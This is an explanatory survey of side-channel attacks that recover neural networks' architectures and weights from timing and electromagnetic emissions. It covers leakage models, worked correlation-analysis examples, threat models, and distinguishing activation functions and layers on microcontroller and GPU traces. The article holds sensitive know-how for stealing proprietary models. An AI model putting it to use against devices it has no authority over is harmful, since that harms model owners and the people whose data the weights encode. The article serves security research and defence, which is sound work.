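# Recovering a Neural Network's Architecture and Weights from Timing and Electromagnetic Side Channels

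## What do a neural network's timing and electromagnetic emissions give away?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Many networks now run on small processors inside products such as wearables, cameras and smart home devices. The processor takes a measurable amount of time to perform each operation, and the currents inside it produce a weak electromagnetic field. Engineers call these side channels, which are physical effects of a computation that carry information about the data processed.

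Researchers, working mostly with small embedded processors, have used timing and electromagnetic emissions together to recover an unknown network's architecture and weights. The methods come from cryptography, where they were used to recover secret keys.

### Neurons, architecture and parameters

A network consists of simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies every input by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds one further number called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, the activation function:

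output = activation(Σ weight × input + bias)

A neuron with inputs 2 and −1, weights 0.5 and 3, and a bias of 1 has a weighted sum of 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 + 1 = −1. If its activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the neuron outputs 0. If it is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the neuron outputs about 0.27. Two other common functions are tanh, which resembles the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1, and softmax, which turns the values of a final layer into probabilities that add up to 1.

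In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of network, each neuron sends its output to every neuron in the next layer. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images in this literature, slide small grids of weights across the image, so many positions share the same weights.

A network's architecture consists of the types and number of its layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation functions. Its parameters are the weights and biases. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) makes the same distinction between "macro-parameters" and "micro-parameters". A layer of 200 neurons fed by another layer of 200 can be described in one line, but it has 40,000 weights and 200 biases. Training sets the weights and biases. Inference, which means running the trained network on an input, uses them without changing them, and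 is what a customer's device normally does.

### Why owners keep both secret

Training a good network takes time and money, and choosing its architecture takes skill, so a thief who copies one avoids considerable work and expense. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), which presents the first electromagnetic attack to recover a whole network, gives an example from the payments industry. EMVCo, the standards body that Mastercard and Visa formed, requires deep learning in its security evaluations, so the laboratories that test payment products build networks for these evaluations and guard them as trade secrets.

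Privacy is a second reason. Weights can encode traces of the training data, which matters when the data are medical records.

Stealing a network also makes other attacks easier. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes theft as turning a black box, where an attacker sees only inputs and outputs, into something close to a white box. An attacker with a faithful copy can search at leisure for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network go wrong, and these tend to work on the original too. The review also lists membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, but a copy seems to help less with this. It cites a formal result that the best such attack needs only the network's loss, a measure of how far its prediction is from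 the correct answer, so knowing the weights adds nothing once an attacker can obtain the loss.

Owners can block the most obvious ways to copy a neural network by disabling memory readout and obfuscating the code. An attacker might then query the device many times and train a substitute on its outputs, but this works poorly without a good idea of the architecture. Side channels offer another method, because a protected chip still has to perform the network's arithmetic, which affects its timing and electromagnetic emissions.

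### Why computation leaks

A program's running time depends on which instructions the processor executes. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) lists the causes of timing variation in encryption software: branches in the code, shortcuts that skip unnecessary work, data already in fast memory, and multiply or divide instructions whose duration varies with the numbers. Neural networks have the same features. ReLU needs little more than a comparison with zero, while the sigmoid and tanh need an exponential and a division, which are hard to implement in constant time.

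A chip's electromagnetic field comes from its transistors. When a transistor switches, charge moves, which consumes power and emits radiation. In CMOS, the standard chip technology, current ideally flows only when part of the circuit changes its logic state. A clock governs those changes, so the emissions reflect the events of each clock cycle (Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, *The EM Side–Channel(s)*). Which transistors switch depends partly on the instruction and partly on the data. For example, adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*).

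The data a chip is processing has only a small effect on the measurements. Kocher and colleagues recorded the power consumption of a smart card during 4,000 encryptions and sorted the recordings by one bit of a value the card computed. At the moment the card computed that value, the measurements averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Both groups had a standard deviation of about 10 units, twice the gap between the averages, so a single measurement was not enough to determine the bit. But averaging about 2,000 recordings in each group reduces the uncertainty in the difference to roughly 0.3 units, which makes a gap of 5 unmistakable. The experiment measured power, but the same currents produce the electromagnetic field, and the same statistics apply to it.

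The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the data-dependent part of a measurement relative to everything else in it. A low ratio means the attacker must collect more measurements, but it seldom rules out an attack of this kind.

### Reading operations from a trace

A trace is a series of measurements of the side-channel signal's strength, recorded during one run of the network. The most direct way to use traces is simple analysis, which means reading operations and their durations straight from one or a few traces.

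The classic case is RSA, a widely used encryption method. A common implementation works through the secret key bit by bit, performing a squaring for every bit and an extra multiplication only where the bit is 1. Kocher and colleagues show a power trace in which multiplications appear as taller peaks than squarings. A short peak followed by a tall one means the bit is 1, and a short peak alone means it is 0, so an analyst can read the key by eye. When a neural network runs on a simple processor, the visible pattern consists of multiplications followed by an activation function, repeated for each neuron.

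Weights are harder to see, because multiplying by 0.43 produces a signal much like that of multiplying by 0.44. An attacker has to recover them statistically, by testing predictions against the measurements.

### Leakage models and correlation analysis

A leakage model is a rule for predicting the signal's strength from the data being processed. The two most common models both count bits.

The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it:

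HW(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

where each xᵢ is one bit of x. The byte 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two successive values is the number of bits that change from one to the next. If the byte 10010011 replaces 10110010, two bits flip and the distance is 2, although both bytes have a weight of 4.

Hamming distance follows more directly from the physics, because switching causes the current. Hamming weight is the special case in which the old value is all zeros. Batina and colleagues use Hamming weight for microcontrollers, small single-chip computers, because these reset the wires that carry data to zero before each instruction, so every 1 bit that arrives is also a flip. For graphics processors and custom or reconfigurable chips, attackers more often choose Hamming distance. Both rules are crude. Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater point out in *Power and Electromagnetic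 Analysis* that they consider only the number of bit transitions, so a flip from 0 to 1 counts the same as a flip from 1 to 0, even if the two differ in the real circuit.

Correlation analysis tests each candidate value of a secret by how well its predicted leakage matches many traces. Its usual names are CPA when the measurements are of power and CEMA when they are electromagnetic. Koeune and Standaert, in *A Tutorial on Physical Security and Side-Channel Attacks*, break it into three steps. The attacker predicts the leakage for every candidate and every known input, measures the device on the same inputs, and then computes the correlation between each candidate's predictions P and the measurements M:

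ρ = (mean(M × P) − mean(M) × mean(P)) / (σ(M) × σ(P))

Here σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the correct candidate should stand out.

In a toy example with invented measurements, a device multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, either 3 or 5. The signal grows with the number of 1s in the product's binary form (its Hamming weight).

| Known input | Product if the weight is 3 | Its 1 bits | Product if the weight is 5 | Its 1 bits | Measured signal |
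|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 6.0 |

The predictions for a weight of 3 correlate with the measurements at more than 0.99, and those for a weight of 5 at about −0.08. The secret weight could be 3 or 6, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many of them are 1, so both weights lead to identical predictions. A leakage model can distinguish only candidates for which it predicts different signals.

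Real traces are far noisier than this. In Koeune and Standaert's example of an attack on the DES cipher, the correct part of the key becomes distinguishable after 500 measurements, and Batina and colleagues note that an attacker sometimes needs millions. The work remains manageable because the attacker can recover the secret in small pieces, one weight or even one byte of a weight at a time, and can reuse the same traces for each piece.

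### One recording, two channels

One electromagnetic recording can give an attacker both timing and emission data, because the trace shows when each operation starts and stops. Batina and colleagues used the same kind of trace to time activation functions and to find weights.

The recording also contains more information than a measurement of total running time. Koeune and Standaert describe the difference in terms of dimensions. Timing a whole run yields one number, measuring power yields a curve over time, and measuring the field yields a curve for each position of the sensor, which can help to separate one part of the chip from another. Kocher and colleagues give two examples of what the curve adds. In the first, two traces from one device match, diverge, and then match again, because the calculation reached a branch in the code and took 20 clock cycles on one path and 41 on the other.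 Timing the whole run would have revealed the 21 extra cycles but not where they arose. In the second, two runs of an operation take exactly the same total time, but their traces differ strongly in height, a difference that timing alone would have missed.

Timing mostly distinguishes operations, such as a ReLU from a sigmoid, and so helps reveal the architecture, while signal strength mostly distinguishes data and so helps reveal the weights. Koeune and Standaert make a similar division, in which timing and simple analysis reveal the data indirectly, through the operations performed, and statistical methods reveal them directly. But signal strength can also distinguish operations, as the height of the peaks did in the RSA trace, and timing can depend on the data, as when a multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others.

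Extracting this information is easiest on a processor that performs one operation at a time. When a chip performs many at once, their emissions overlap, making it hard to see where any one operation starts and ends. The bits that the attacker cannot predict also add noise to the signal from the bits that the attacker can predict.

### From smart cards to neural networks

Governments worried about such leaks long before academics wrote about them, and the United States ran a classified programme, TEMPEST, to stop secrets escaping through electromagnetic emissions. The open literature on using such leaks to attack cryptography begins with Kocher's 1996 paper on timing. Kocher timed a million modular multiplications, the basic step of RSA, and found that their times varied by only about 1 percent around the average, which was enough to test guesses at the key. For each guess at the next bits,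 Kocher subtracted the time the guess implied from the measured totals and checked whether the remaining variation shrank. With 250 measurements, the test favoured the correct guess over a wrong one in 88 percent of trials.

Power analysis followed in June 1998, when Kocher (1998) announced three attacks of increasing sophistication and reported that all of the many smart cards tested were vulnerable. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun then described how to find keys from power measurements in *Differential Power Analysis*. Jean-Jacques Quisquater and David Samyde applied the idea to the electromagnetic field in 2000. *ElectroMagnetic Analysis (EMA)* (2001) reported results at least as good as those from power, and Gandolfi, Mourtel and Olivier (2001) published further experimental results in *Electromagnetic Analysis*. Correlation analysis dates from 2004, when Brier, Clavier and Olivier derived it from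 the Hamming distance model in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*.

Neural networks became a target around 2018. Lejla Batina, Shivam Bhasin, Dirmanto Jap and Stjepan Picek credit Hua and colleagues with the first reverse engineering of convolutional networks through side channels, namely memory accesses and timing. That attack required a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit planted in the device, and access to the original training data. Batina's group needed neither. Their 2018 preprint, *CSI Neural Network*, presented the work as an attack through power side channels. The 2019 published version named the electromagnetic channel in its title and reported recovering both architecture and weights from networks running on two ordinary microcontrollers.

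## What must an attacker be able to do and know?

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, measure and control, and what the attacker already knows. Published attacks on neural networks depend heavily on their threat models. An attack that requires ten days of recording on a device with its cooling removed should concern a company that sells cameras to the public more than a bank that keeps its machines in a locked room.

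The attacks are passive, which means that the attacker observes the device without disturbing its operation. Méndez Real and Salvador count feeding the network arbitrary inputs as normal, authorised use, so even a passive attacker may have a good deal of control. The two channels make different demands:

| | Timing of operations | Strength of the emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Architecture | Weights |
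| Closeness | Near enough to record a trace | A probe at the chip in nearly all studies |
| Inputs | Known in most studies, but not always necessary | Known, and sometimes chosen |
| Repeated runs | From one to a few thousand | About a thousand on a simple microcontroller, up to 20 million on an edge GPU |
| Software and number format | Useful, for reference timings | Necessary, to predict intermediate values |
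| Architecture | Unknown at the start | Known, or recovered first |
| Countermeasures | None | None |

*Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) is an exception to the first row. Its attack uses timing to recover weights, which requires chosen inputs and an architecture recovered beforehand. The attack takes its timings from power measurements, not from the electromagnetic field.

### Reaching the chip

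Batina and colleagues mechanically opened their chip's package to get cleaner measurements. They say their findings also hold for an unopened chip, given suitable antennas and a more advanced setup, but they treated this as out of scope and reported no test of it.

Later work partly supports the claim. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two edge GPUs, which are small graphics processors built to run networks inside devices. They assumed an attacker who can open the device and place probes freely. They removed the heatsinks, the metal blocks that cool the chips, but did not have to cut into the chips because this type of package leaves the silicon accessible.

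All of this is near-field work, with the probe almost touching its target. In the far field, the emissions travel as ordinary radio waves and an antenna can pick them up from a distance. A common formula puts the boundary between the two at

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, applied it to a large desktop GPU. The chip is 2.5 cm across and runs at 2.565 GHz, which gives a wavelength of about 12 cm and a boundary about 1 cm away. The figure is rough, since parts other than the chip may be radiating.

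They then detected leakage from the GPU at a distance of 100 cm, through glass. An attacker who can work from there needs far less access, which matters because removing a consumer GPU's heatsink risks damage or a shutdown that would reveal the attack. But detecting leakage is much easier than recovering weights. The usual test checks whether recordings made with a fixed value differ statistically from recordings made with random ones. As Horvath and colleagues point out in *BarraCUDA*, it detects any difference, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

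The far-field threat model in *Kraken* also gives the attacker other advantages. Horvath and colleagues assume that the target is a publicly available language model whose owner has customised it by changing a small subset of the weights. The attacker has already identified the model and knows its inputs, so only the changed weights are secret. For a fully proprietary model, the attacker would have to recover all the weights.

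### Known inputs, chosen inputs and many runs

Correlation analysis works only if the attacker knows the device's inputs. Batina's group therefore assumed a known-input attack, in which the attacker sees none of the intermediate values. They fed the network random numbers and could also see its outputs.

Choosing the inputs is a stronger power than knowing them, and attacks on some hardware require it. Certain GPU instructions multiply four inputs by four weights and store only the sum of the products. If each weight is an 8-bit integer, the attacker has to consider 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Setting three of the inputs to zero removes three weights from the sum and leaves 256 candidates for the fourth. Horvath and colleagues therefore required chosen inputs in *BarraCUDA* for 8-bit integer weights, but only known inputs for 16-bit floating-point weights, which the hardware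 handled in a way that let them attack one weight at a time. Maji and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker fully controlled the inputs but could not change their format, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 255 that an image network might expect.

The attacker also needs enough time with the device to record traces. Batina's group used 1,000 traces in their experiments on single weights. On edge GPUs, the number of traces needed varied greatly from weight to weight, and the *BarraCUDA* experiments used up to 20 million. Recording took ten days on the older of the two boards and one day on the newer.

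The traces must be aligned so that the same moment in each corresponds to the same operation. Batina's group synchronised their recordings with signals marking the start and stop of the computation. Maji's group used similar trigger signals and kept the chip's peripherals, such as its communication interfaces and data converters, inactive while the network ran. They defend this as realistic because a device normally collects its data, runs the network, and then acts on the result. That is a fair argument about peripherals, but the trigger signals are harder to defend. Researchers who program the device can add them, whereas a commercial product has no reason to include them. An attacker can manage without these signals, however. The *BarraCUDA* recordings started from the emissions of the network's first layer, which made the timing unsteady, and aligning the traces took another day or two.

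### Knowing the software and the network

To predict an intermediate value, an attacker has to know how the device stores numbers and in what order it adds them. Batina's group had written and compiled the target program themselves, and checked the machine code to confirm that it used standard 32-bit floating-point numbers. Horvath's group had to reverse-engineer Nvidia's closed software to find the order of the additions. Both groups also assumed that weights lie between −5 and 5. This is true of most trained networks and leaves about 35,000 candidates for a 16-bit weight.

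Many attacks also use a profiling device, an identical copy of the target hardware that the attacker controls completely. The attacker runs networks with known weights on it, learns when and how they leak, and then attacks the real target. The attacker in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) buys the same hardware on the market and knows which software framework the target uses. Horvath's group mention that an attacker without a profiling device could instead search through all possible intermediate values, which they consider feasible but slow.

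The studies differ most clearly in what the attacker knows about the architecture. Batina's attacker knows only that the device runs a neural network. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) also assumes no prior knowledge of the network, since the attack aims to recover its architecture. Attacks aimed only at weights usually assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that architectures are often public or easy to infer. The device's purpose is also a clue. Joud and colleagues note that a product that analyses images probably contains a convolutional network.

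### How common these assumptions are

The fullest comparison of these attacks is *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), which surveys those that use power and electromagnetic measurements. It identifies three common assumptions: the attacker is physically close to a device without countermeasures, can record and analyse traces, and has an identical device for profiling.

Beyond these, the assumptions depend on the target. The survey lists twelve studies that recover only the architecture, of which seven assume known inputs and five assume no such knowledge. Of the eleven that recover weights, all assume known inputs. Seven of the eleven also take the architecture as given, while the other four, including Batina's, recover it first. Two require knowledge of the hardware's internal design as well. (The survey's table has one slip that matters here. It lists Maji's work as a statistical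 attack on a reconfigurable chip, when it used timing and simple power analysis on microcontrollers.)

Horváth and colleagues also point out an easily overlooked assumption, that the target is an ordinary network. Studies of architecture recovery generally consider only four activation functions and expect the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer to be square. Horváth and colleagues tested the second expectation by recording one layer with a 1×4 grid and another with a 2×2 grid. The traces looked very similar at first glance, so an attacker who considered only square grids could mistake the first layer for the second and build a faulty copy. However, the traces differed slightly in duration, so an attacker who allowed for both shapes could tell them apart.

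They conclude that the field makes strong assumptions and rarely examines them. The assumption that the target has no countermeasures is especially important, because this depends on the manufacturer, not on the attacker's skill or access. In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a protected neural network. Batina's group knew of no publicly available implementation with such protection.

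### Buyers, insiders and outsiders

Someone who has bought the device can meet most of these conditions. Batina's example is a customer who legally acquires a copy of a network, can feed it inputs, and wants to learn its internal details. This customer can open the case, record for as many days as necessary, and buy a second unit for profiling. For this reason, Qaiss and colleagues call unrestricted physical access a realistic assumption for edge devices.

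Owning the device does not guarantee that an attacker can carry out the attack. The attacker needs to know the exact numbers that enter the network, but the owner of a smart camera controls the scene in front of the lens and may not know the pixel values that reach the first layer. The attacker also needs to run their own networks on a profiling device, which a locked consumer product may not allow. The laboratory studies avoided both problems by using devices that the researchers could program freely.

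The attacker may also be an insider. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* mentions members of a chip's design team and employees of companies that host neural networks. The 2024 survey gives the hypothetical example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. Insiders can get close to the hardware and may know a lot about it, but they might struggle to remove a heatsink or record for days unnoticed.

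An outsider, such as a visitor or someone in the next room, meets few of the conditions. The far-field work reduces the need to be close to the chip, but the outsider still has to know the inputs and observe a great many runs. Some chips, however, have built-in power sensors that software can read. Attackers have used these to work out architectures remotely, but Qaiss's group doubt that the readings are fine enough to recover weights. An attacker can also time a device's replies to queries without any equipment near the chip, but this gives only the total duration of each run.

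### Attackers who only send queries

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) distinguishes between physical attacks, attacks that use software side channels such as memory access patterns, and attacks that rely on queries alone. A query-only attacker sends inputs and collects outputs and needs no access to the hardware, so this is the natural approach to a network that runs on a company's servers.

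Joud's group distinguish two goals for such an attacker. Accuracy means performing the original's task well, while fidelity means giving the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. An attacker who only wants accuracy can train a new network on the original's answers without recovering its weights. Exact recovery is harder. The best-known methods work on networks that use ReLU. They search for inputs at which a single neuron is about to switch between zero and a positive output, because the positions of these points reveal the weights. According to Qaiss's group, these methods depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on relatively small or simple networks. Many deployed networks use 16 bits or fewer.

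The owner of a network can also limit the number of queries, return less detailed outputs or add noise to them. These measures do little against an attacker who measures the chip, because correlation analysis uses the intermediate values inside the device and doesn't need detailed outputs. A query limit would slow the collection of traces only if the device itself enforced it. An attacker with physical access can usually send queries too, and so can combine the outputs with the measurements.

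### Evidence of real thefts

A brief search found no documented case of anyone stealing a neural network through timing or electromagnetic measurements outside a laboratory. The ultrasound machine is a hypothetical example, and so is the fitness tracker that Maji's group use to illustrate their threat model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because a device's maker has no way to notice a thief measuring it at home. A better reason to think such thefts are rare is that published research has not yet achieved a complete one. Qaiss's group know of no attack that has recovered the weights of every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device.

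Nvidia acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and recommended that users follow guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. But a company that sells its devices to the public cannot prevent its customers from having physical access to them.

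## How do timing patterns reveal the structure of a network?

A simple microcontroller performs one operation at a time, so a trace of a run is a timeline of the calculation. Simple analysis lists the operations by finding repeated patterns in the trace and measuring how long each one lasts.

Timing patterns can reveal a network's structure because different operations look different on a trace. Maji and colleagues found that multiplications, additions and ReLUs each produced distinct peaks in a microcontroller's power consumption. The peaks were easy to see partly because the chip's peripherals, which can change its power consumption considerably, were inactive.

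### Counting neurons

Batina and colleagues started with a network that had a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) of six neurons. Its trace showed a series of multiplications followed by a sigmoid, repeated six times, so they could count the neurons by eye. They could still count them in networks with two and three hidden layers, and on a 32-bit ARM chip with a lower signal-to-noise ratio than their first, 8-bit chip. Counting the neurons in the output layer gives the number of classes, the labels the network can choose between.

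The number of multiplications in each pattern is informative too, because a neuron performs one for each of its inputs. On the ARM chip, Batina's group recorded a network with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons. A close-up of one neuron shows 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, and the same pattern occurs 50 times. This fits the last hidden layer, in which 50 neurons each receive the outputs of 20 others. (Batina's group label it the third hidden layer, but that layer has 20 neurons with 30 inputs each.)

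The total duration of a layer is much less useful than the repetitions within it. A layer of 50 neurons with 20 inputs each and a layer of 20 neurons with 50 inputs each both need 1,000 multiplications, so they would take similar amounts of time. An attacker who can see the repetitions can tell them apart.

Neurons remain countable even if the device performs each neuron's multiplications in a random order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tests this kind of shuffling as a way to protect the weights, and compares power traces of a hidden layer with and without it. An observer could count the neurons by eye in both cases, because shuffling changes the order of the multiplications but not their number.

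The counting takes more work for larger networks. One run of the network with four hidden layers took 9.8 milliseconds, too long for Batina's group to record easily at a reasonable resolution, so they recorded two consecutive layers at a time.

### Timing the activation functions

Once the attacker has found an activation function on the trace, its duration helps to identify it. Batina's group timed four functions on the 8-bit chip, taking 2,000 measurements of each with random inputs between −2 and 2. The times are in nanoseconds (billionths of a second):

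| Activation function | Shortest | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5,879 | 5,975 | 6,069 |
| Sigmoid | 152,155 | 189,144 | 222,102 |
| Tanh | 51,909 | 184,864 | 210,663 |
| Softmax | 724,366 | 813,712 | 877,194 |

ReLU is fastest because it avoids the exponential and the division that slow down sigmoid and tanh. Softmax needs an exponential for every neuron in the output layer, so its running time also depends on the number of classes.

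Each function's duration also varies with its input. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, explain how this can happen even with ReLU. The program compares the input with zero, then branches to either keep the value or replace it. The two branches may contain different instructions, and the jump's duration may depend on whether the processor has already fetched the code it needs.

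ReLU and softmax are easy to recognise from these figures. The slowest ReLU took 6,069 ns, and no other function finished in under 51,909 ns. The fastest softmax took more than three times as long as the slowest sigmoid.

Sigmoid and tanh are harder to distinguish. Their mean times differ by only 4,280 ns, or about 2 percent, while the time for sigmoid alone varied by almost 70,000 ns across inputs. But their minimum times are far apart, at 152,155 ns for sigmoid and 51,909 ns for tanh. If an attacker times an unknown function at 185,000 ns, it could be sigmoid or tanh, but not ReLU or softmax. If a second input then takes 60,000 ns, the function must be tanh, because no sigmoid was that fast.

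The attacker may have to try several inputs before seeing such a short time. The longest tanh measurement was 210,663 ns and the mean was 184,864 ns, so at most 44 percent of the tanh measurements can have been shorter than the fastest sigmoid. The rest fell within the range of the sigmoid times, so a single measurement would fail to identify a tanh more often than not.

A more thorough method is to plot the duration against the function's input and compare the shapes. Batina's group found that the plot for tanh was more symmetric around zero than the one for sigmoid. When presenting the work, they noted that an attacker can prepare such timing profiles in advance for different software libraries.

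### Why a timing profile does not carry over

The timing profile has to match the target's chip. On the ARM chip, sigmoid and tanh had similar minimum times but tanh had the higher mean and maximum, whereas on the 8-bit chip their minimums differed and their means were close. An attacker who had learned on the 8-bit chip to recognise tanh by its short minimum could easily mistake it for sigmoid on the ARM chip. Batina's group still found that each function had a distinctive timing pattern on the ARM chip.

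An activation function's timing profile depends on the code as well as on the chip, so two programs that compute the same tanh can have different profiles. Takatoi, Sugawara and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Electromagnetic Analysis Against Activation Functions of Deep Neural Networks*, reproduced the two timing plots in a simulator of a board that uses the 8-bit chip. The plots differed because the program used the tanh function from the standard C++ library, which takes equally long for positive and negative inputs. When they instead calculated tanh from exponentials, its plot had the same shape as the sigmoid's, and the two functions became very difficult to distinguish.

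The two groups' measurements on real chips also differ, although both used the same chip model. Takatoi's group measured 13.76 microseconds for ReLU, more than twice the 6 microseconds that Batina's group found. The gap presumably comes from the code, or from where each group marked the function's start and end. Softmax was faster in Takatoi's measurements, at 695.52 microseconds against a mean of about 814, but a difference in the number of output neurons could explain this. Takatoi's group also found tanh slightly slower than sigmoid, at 204.35 microseconds against 190.79, whereas Batina's group found tanh slightly faster on average.

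Takatoi's group also object that an attacker cannot calculate the weighted sum entering an activation function without knowing the weights and the bias, and they conclude that the timing attack is impossible without this knowledge. This is true of plots of duration against input, and Batina's group did recover a layer's weights before identifying its activation function. But an attacker can make the simpler comparison of minimum, mean and maximum times without knowing any individual sum, although this is reliable only if the sums cover roughly the same range as the inputs used to build the profile.

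### Recognising the steps inside a function

To avoid these problems, Takatoi's group looked at the shape of the trace during the activation function. They used small networks trained on a logic problem with three inputs, and examined the first neuron of the first hidden layer. After removing much of the noise, they could distinguish the individual multiplications, the additions and the bias, and then the steps of the activation function.

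Softmax showed a repeated exponential pattern, and ReLU showed no exponential at all. Sigmoid and tanh looked similar, except that tanh had two extra peaks. Takatoi's group attribute these to an additional multiplication and subtraction, which appear when tanh is written in terms of the exponential:

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

tanh(x) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1

With this method, the attacker does not need to know or vary the inputs. Takatoi's group say that it needs only one or a few measurements, but each of theirs was an average of 400 traces, so the reduction from the earlier study's 2,000 measurements per function is smaller than it sounds. They also smoothed the traces to different degrees for different functions, and an attacker who did not yet know the function would have to find a suitable degree by trial and error. This matters less for sigmoid and tanh, the hardest pair to separate,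 because the group smoothed both to the same degree.

The method might also work where timing fails. Tyvodar's group have written activation functions that take the same number of clock cycles for every input. Takatoi's group argue that the steps of such a function could still be visible on a trace, but they left testing this to future work.

They also left out several newer functions that closely resemble ReLU. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of turning them into zero, and matches ReLU for positive ones. They expected their method to have difficulty with such functions, and returned to the problem two years later in *The Limits of SEMA on Distinguishing Similar Activation Functions* (2022). The four functions in the earlier experiments are therefore fairly easy to tell apart. An attacker who assumes the target uses one of them could confidently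 choose the wrong function.

### Convolutional networks and pooling

A convolutional layer produces a highly repetitive trace because it reuses its grid of weights across the image. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, an attacker can combine these patterns with their durations to infer the size of the grid and how far it moves at each step. The survey adds that counting layers from repetitions works for simpler models but becomes harder on chips that perform many operations in parallel.

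Convolutional networks usually have pooling layers, which shrink the image by replacing each small block of values with a single one. Max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling takes the mean, so a block containing 2, 7, 1 and 4 becomes 7 under max pooling and 3.5 under average pooling. To find the maximum, the processor compares each value with the largest so far and keeps the larger. To find the average, it adds the values and divides. Batina's group say that these different operations make the two types easy to tell apart, and that an attacker could also guess max pooling, since most convolutional networks use it. All three pooling layers in the network they attacked used max pooling, so they did not have to make the distinction.

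*Like an Open Book* (Joud, Moellic and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct study of how much structure simple analysis can reveal. Its title refers to "simple power analysis", the technique's traditional name, but the study used electromagnetic traces. They came from a Cortex-M7, a more powerful 32-bit microcontroller than those in the earlier experiments, running multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks.

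Joud's group combined pattern recognition with knowledge of how people normally design networks, which narrows down the plausible architectures. They also drew on the code of CMSIS-NN, a widely used Arm library for running neural networks on the company's microcontrollers. An attacker who has studied the library knows in what order it performs the operations of each type of layer, and so what to look for on the trace.

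They found that recovering the architecture was simpler than recovering the weights, apart from a few challenging cases. According to the comparison by Horváth and colleagues, this attack recovers the number and types of layers without known inputs, while Batina's also recovers the number of neurons and the activation functions but requires known inputs. Gharbi (2024), announcing a talk by Joud, adds that the networks were quantised, meaning they stored numbers in a compact, less precise format, as networks on small devices often do. The result matters for real products because CMSIS-NN is so widely used. It applies less to a manufacturer that writes its own code, since the attacker could not study that code in advance.

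### Where one layer ends and the next begins

Simple analysis can reveal every neuron without showing which layer each belongs to. This is a particular problem with multilayer perceptrons, because every layer repeats the same sequence of multiplications followed by activation functions, so Batina's group describe these networks as a possible worst case for the attacker. In a convolutional network, a change from convolution to pooling is much easier to notice.

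Their network with two hidden layers of six and five neurons illustrates the difficulty. Its hidden layers appear on the trace as eleven neurons in a row, which could also be a single layer of eleven. In a single layer, all eleven neurons would receive the network's original inputs, but in the real network the last five receive the outputs of the first six. A copy with the boundary in the wrong place would therefore feed the wrong numbers into those five neurons, and an attacker relying on it would make wrong predictions when trying to recover their weights.

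Batina's group could identify the boundaries from small features on the traces, but only "with low confidence". They settled where the boundaries were by using correlation analysis to test which set of inputs better explained the emissions from each neuron's multiplications.

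## How can electromagnetic measurements reveal the weights?

Correlation analysis, which was used to find the boundaries between layers, is also the main way to recover weights. The attacker works on one multiplication of a known input by a secret weight at a time, and predicts the signal when the chip stores the product. Batina and colleagues targeted this step rather than the multiplication because compilers translate a multiplication differently for different chips, but every version has to store the result.

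### Ranking the candidates for one weight

The attacker ranks the candidate weights using Pearson's correlation, the formula given earlier, with the number of 1 bits in each product as the prediction. The formula uses only deviations from the average, so adding 1 to every prediction doesn't change the correlation.

Suppose that the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7, and there is no noise. The products are 3, 6, 15 and 21, or 11, 110, 1111 and 10101 in binary, so the signal is 2, 2, 4 and 3. A candidate weight of 2 leads to products of 2, 4, 10 and 14, and predictions of 1, 1, 2 and 3. The top of the fraction in the formula comes to 0.4375 and the bottom to 0.6875, which gives a correlation of about 0.64. The other small candidates compare as follows:

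| Candidate weight | Predicted signal for inputs 1, 2, 5 and 7 | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.90 |
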